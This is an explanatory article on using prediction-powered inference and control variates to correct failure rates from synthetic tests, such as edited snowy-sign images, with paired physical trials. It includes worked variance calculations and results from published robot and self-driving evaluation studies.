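Synthetic tests can be too harsh or too lenient, so a tester who needs an actual failure rate has to measure their error. The simplest way is to run some physical trials, make an edited version of each, and subtract the failure rate on the edited versions from the failure rate in the physical trials. Adding that difference to the failure rate on a much larger set of edited images corrects the estimate.

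Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, after *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which combines many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) applies it to robots. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang et al., 2025) applies control variates, an older and closely related technique, to cars and a walking robot.

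Let $f$ be 1 if the system gets an edited image right and 0 if it doesn't, and let $Y$ be the same for a physical trial. With $N$ edited images and $n$ additional pairs, the estimated real success rate is

$$\hat\mu=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j}_{\text{edited images}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)}_{\text{average physical-minus-synthetic difference}},$$

and its variance is

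$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)}{n}.$$

Suppose a detector finds the sign in 70% of 2,000 edited images (the numbers are invented). The tester also sets up 50 real signs with occluders and makes an edited image to match each one:

| | Found in the physical trial | Missed in the physical trial |
|---|---|---|
| **Found in the edited image** | 29 | 7 |
| **Missed in the edited image** | 2 | 12 |

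In the 50 pairs, the detector finds 36 signs in the edited images and 31 in the physical trials. The average difference is (31 − 36)/50, or −10 points, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 10 = 60%.

For the standard error, the differences $Y-f$ are −1 seven times, +1 twice and 0 otherwise. Their variance is $9/50-0.1^2=0.17$. The variance of the edited results is $0.7\times0.3=0.21$, which gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.21}{2000}+\frac{0.17}{50}}\approx 0.059 .$$

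The standard error is therefore about 5.9 points. The 50 physical trials alone would give an estimate of 62% with a standard error of 6.9 points. Reaching 5.9 with only physical trials would take about 67, so the 2,000 edited images save 17 trials, or about a quarter. This saving is modest, and the combined estimate is still imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 48% to 72%.

More edited images would barely reduce the standard error. Even with an unlimited number, it would be 5.8 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs.

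A better formula gives the edited results less weight. The tester multiplies every $f$ by a number $\lambda$, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any $\lambda$ fixed in advance. With the best choice of $\lambda$, according to Luo and colleagues, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1-\frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right),$$

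where $\rho$ is the correlation between the physical and edited results within pairs. In the example $\rho$ is 0.61 and the best $\lambda$ is about 0.65. The estimate becomes 60.7% and the standard error 5.5 points, as good as 79 physical trials. In practice the tester would have to choose $\lambda$ from earlier data, or accept a very small bias from choosing it with the same 50 pairs.

The saving depends on whether the *same* signs fail in both versions. Suppose the totals stayed at 36 and 31, but the edited result for a sign did not help predict its physical result. The unweighted correction would then have a standard error of 9.4 points, which is worse than ignoring the edited images.

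### Savings in published trials

Badithela's team tested a robot arm on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and compared the results with those from a physics-based simulator. Luo's team at NVIDIA replayed recorded drives in a simulator that reconstructs the scene from the recording. Neither team used generated occluders. The last column shows how many fewer physical trials the combined method needed to match the precision of physical trials alone.

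| Study | Test | Pairs | Correlation | Trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badithela and colleagues | Arm, policy trained on one object | 60 | 0.72 | over 25% |
| Badithela and colleagues | Arm, general policy, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | over 20% |
| Badithela and colleagues | Arm, general policy, three starting positions | 60 | −0.05 | none |
| Luo and colleagues | Car, closest distance to another vehicle at junctions | 138 | 0.995 | 83% |
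| Luo and colleagues | Walking robot, error in speed | 200 | 0.07 | almost none |

Tests with snowy signs probably can't achieve the 83% saving. The simulator replays the same junction with the same vehicles, so the distances are bound to be similar. But detecting a half-covered sign is a yes-or-no result that can change with a small shift in the snow.

The drop from 0.59 to −0.05 came from leaving out one starting position, which was harder than the others in both the simulator and reality. The simulator's results separated the hard position from the easy ones, but they didn't predict which attempts from the easy positions would fail. The same could happen with signs. If a test mixes light and heavy snow, results from edited images and physical signs will correlate because heavy snow is harder in both. The correlation might disappear among signs that are all about half covered, so the tester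 should calculate it separately for each level of coverage.

Luo's team tried to improve the walking robot's result by training a small network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.62. But training the network used up 50 of the 200 pairs, and the variance of the final estimate fell by only about 6%.

### Choosing which physical trials to run

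The correction is valid only if the pairs represent the conditions the tester wants to know about. Badithela and colleagues therefore choose the pairs uniformly at random from the full list of conditions. Luo and colleagues warn that real test data often over-represent "interesting" or dangerous cases.

Suppose that 80% of snowy signs have light snow and 20% have heavy snow, and that edited images overstate the detector's success rate by 2 points in light snow and 25 points in heavy snow. The correct adjustment is $0.8\times2+0.2\times25$, or 6.6 points. A tester who takes half of the pairs from heavy snow will subtract 13.5 points, which makes the estimated success rate about 7 points too low. The tester can avoid this error by calculating a corrected rate for each kind of snow and then averaging the two with weights of 80% and 20%. The tester can then run as many heavy-snow trials as seem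 useful, provided that there are enough light-snow trials to measure the 2-point overstatement.

If physical trials cover only the conditions where tests on edited images predict problems, they can expose false alarms but will miss any dangerous condition that looked safe in those tests. Missing a dangerous condition is the more serious mistake, because nobody will look for a failure where the system has already passed.

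Suppose a synthetic test covers 100 conditions, flags 20 as dangerous and passes 80. The tester runs enough physical trials in each of the 20 flagged conditions to determine whether it is dangerous, and 15 are. Three quarters of the warnings were right, but these trials don't show how many dangerous conditions the test missed, because none were run in the 80 it passed. If 4 of those 80 are dangerous, the test found 15 of 19 dangerous conditions, but if 20 are, it found only 15 of 35.

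To estimate how many dangers the edited images missed, the tester can run physical trials on a random sample of the 80 conditions that passed. If the sample has 10 conditions and all are safe, as many as 19 of the 80 could still be dangerous, at the 95% confidence level. If it has 30 and all are safe, the limit falls to 6. Most of these trials will be uneventful, but there is no estimate without them. RoboART's correlations are informative partly because Majumdar's team ran the arm in all 12 conditions, including those in which the team expected it to do well.
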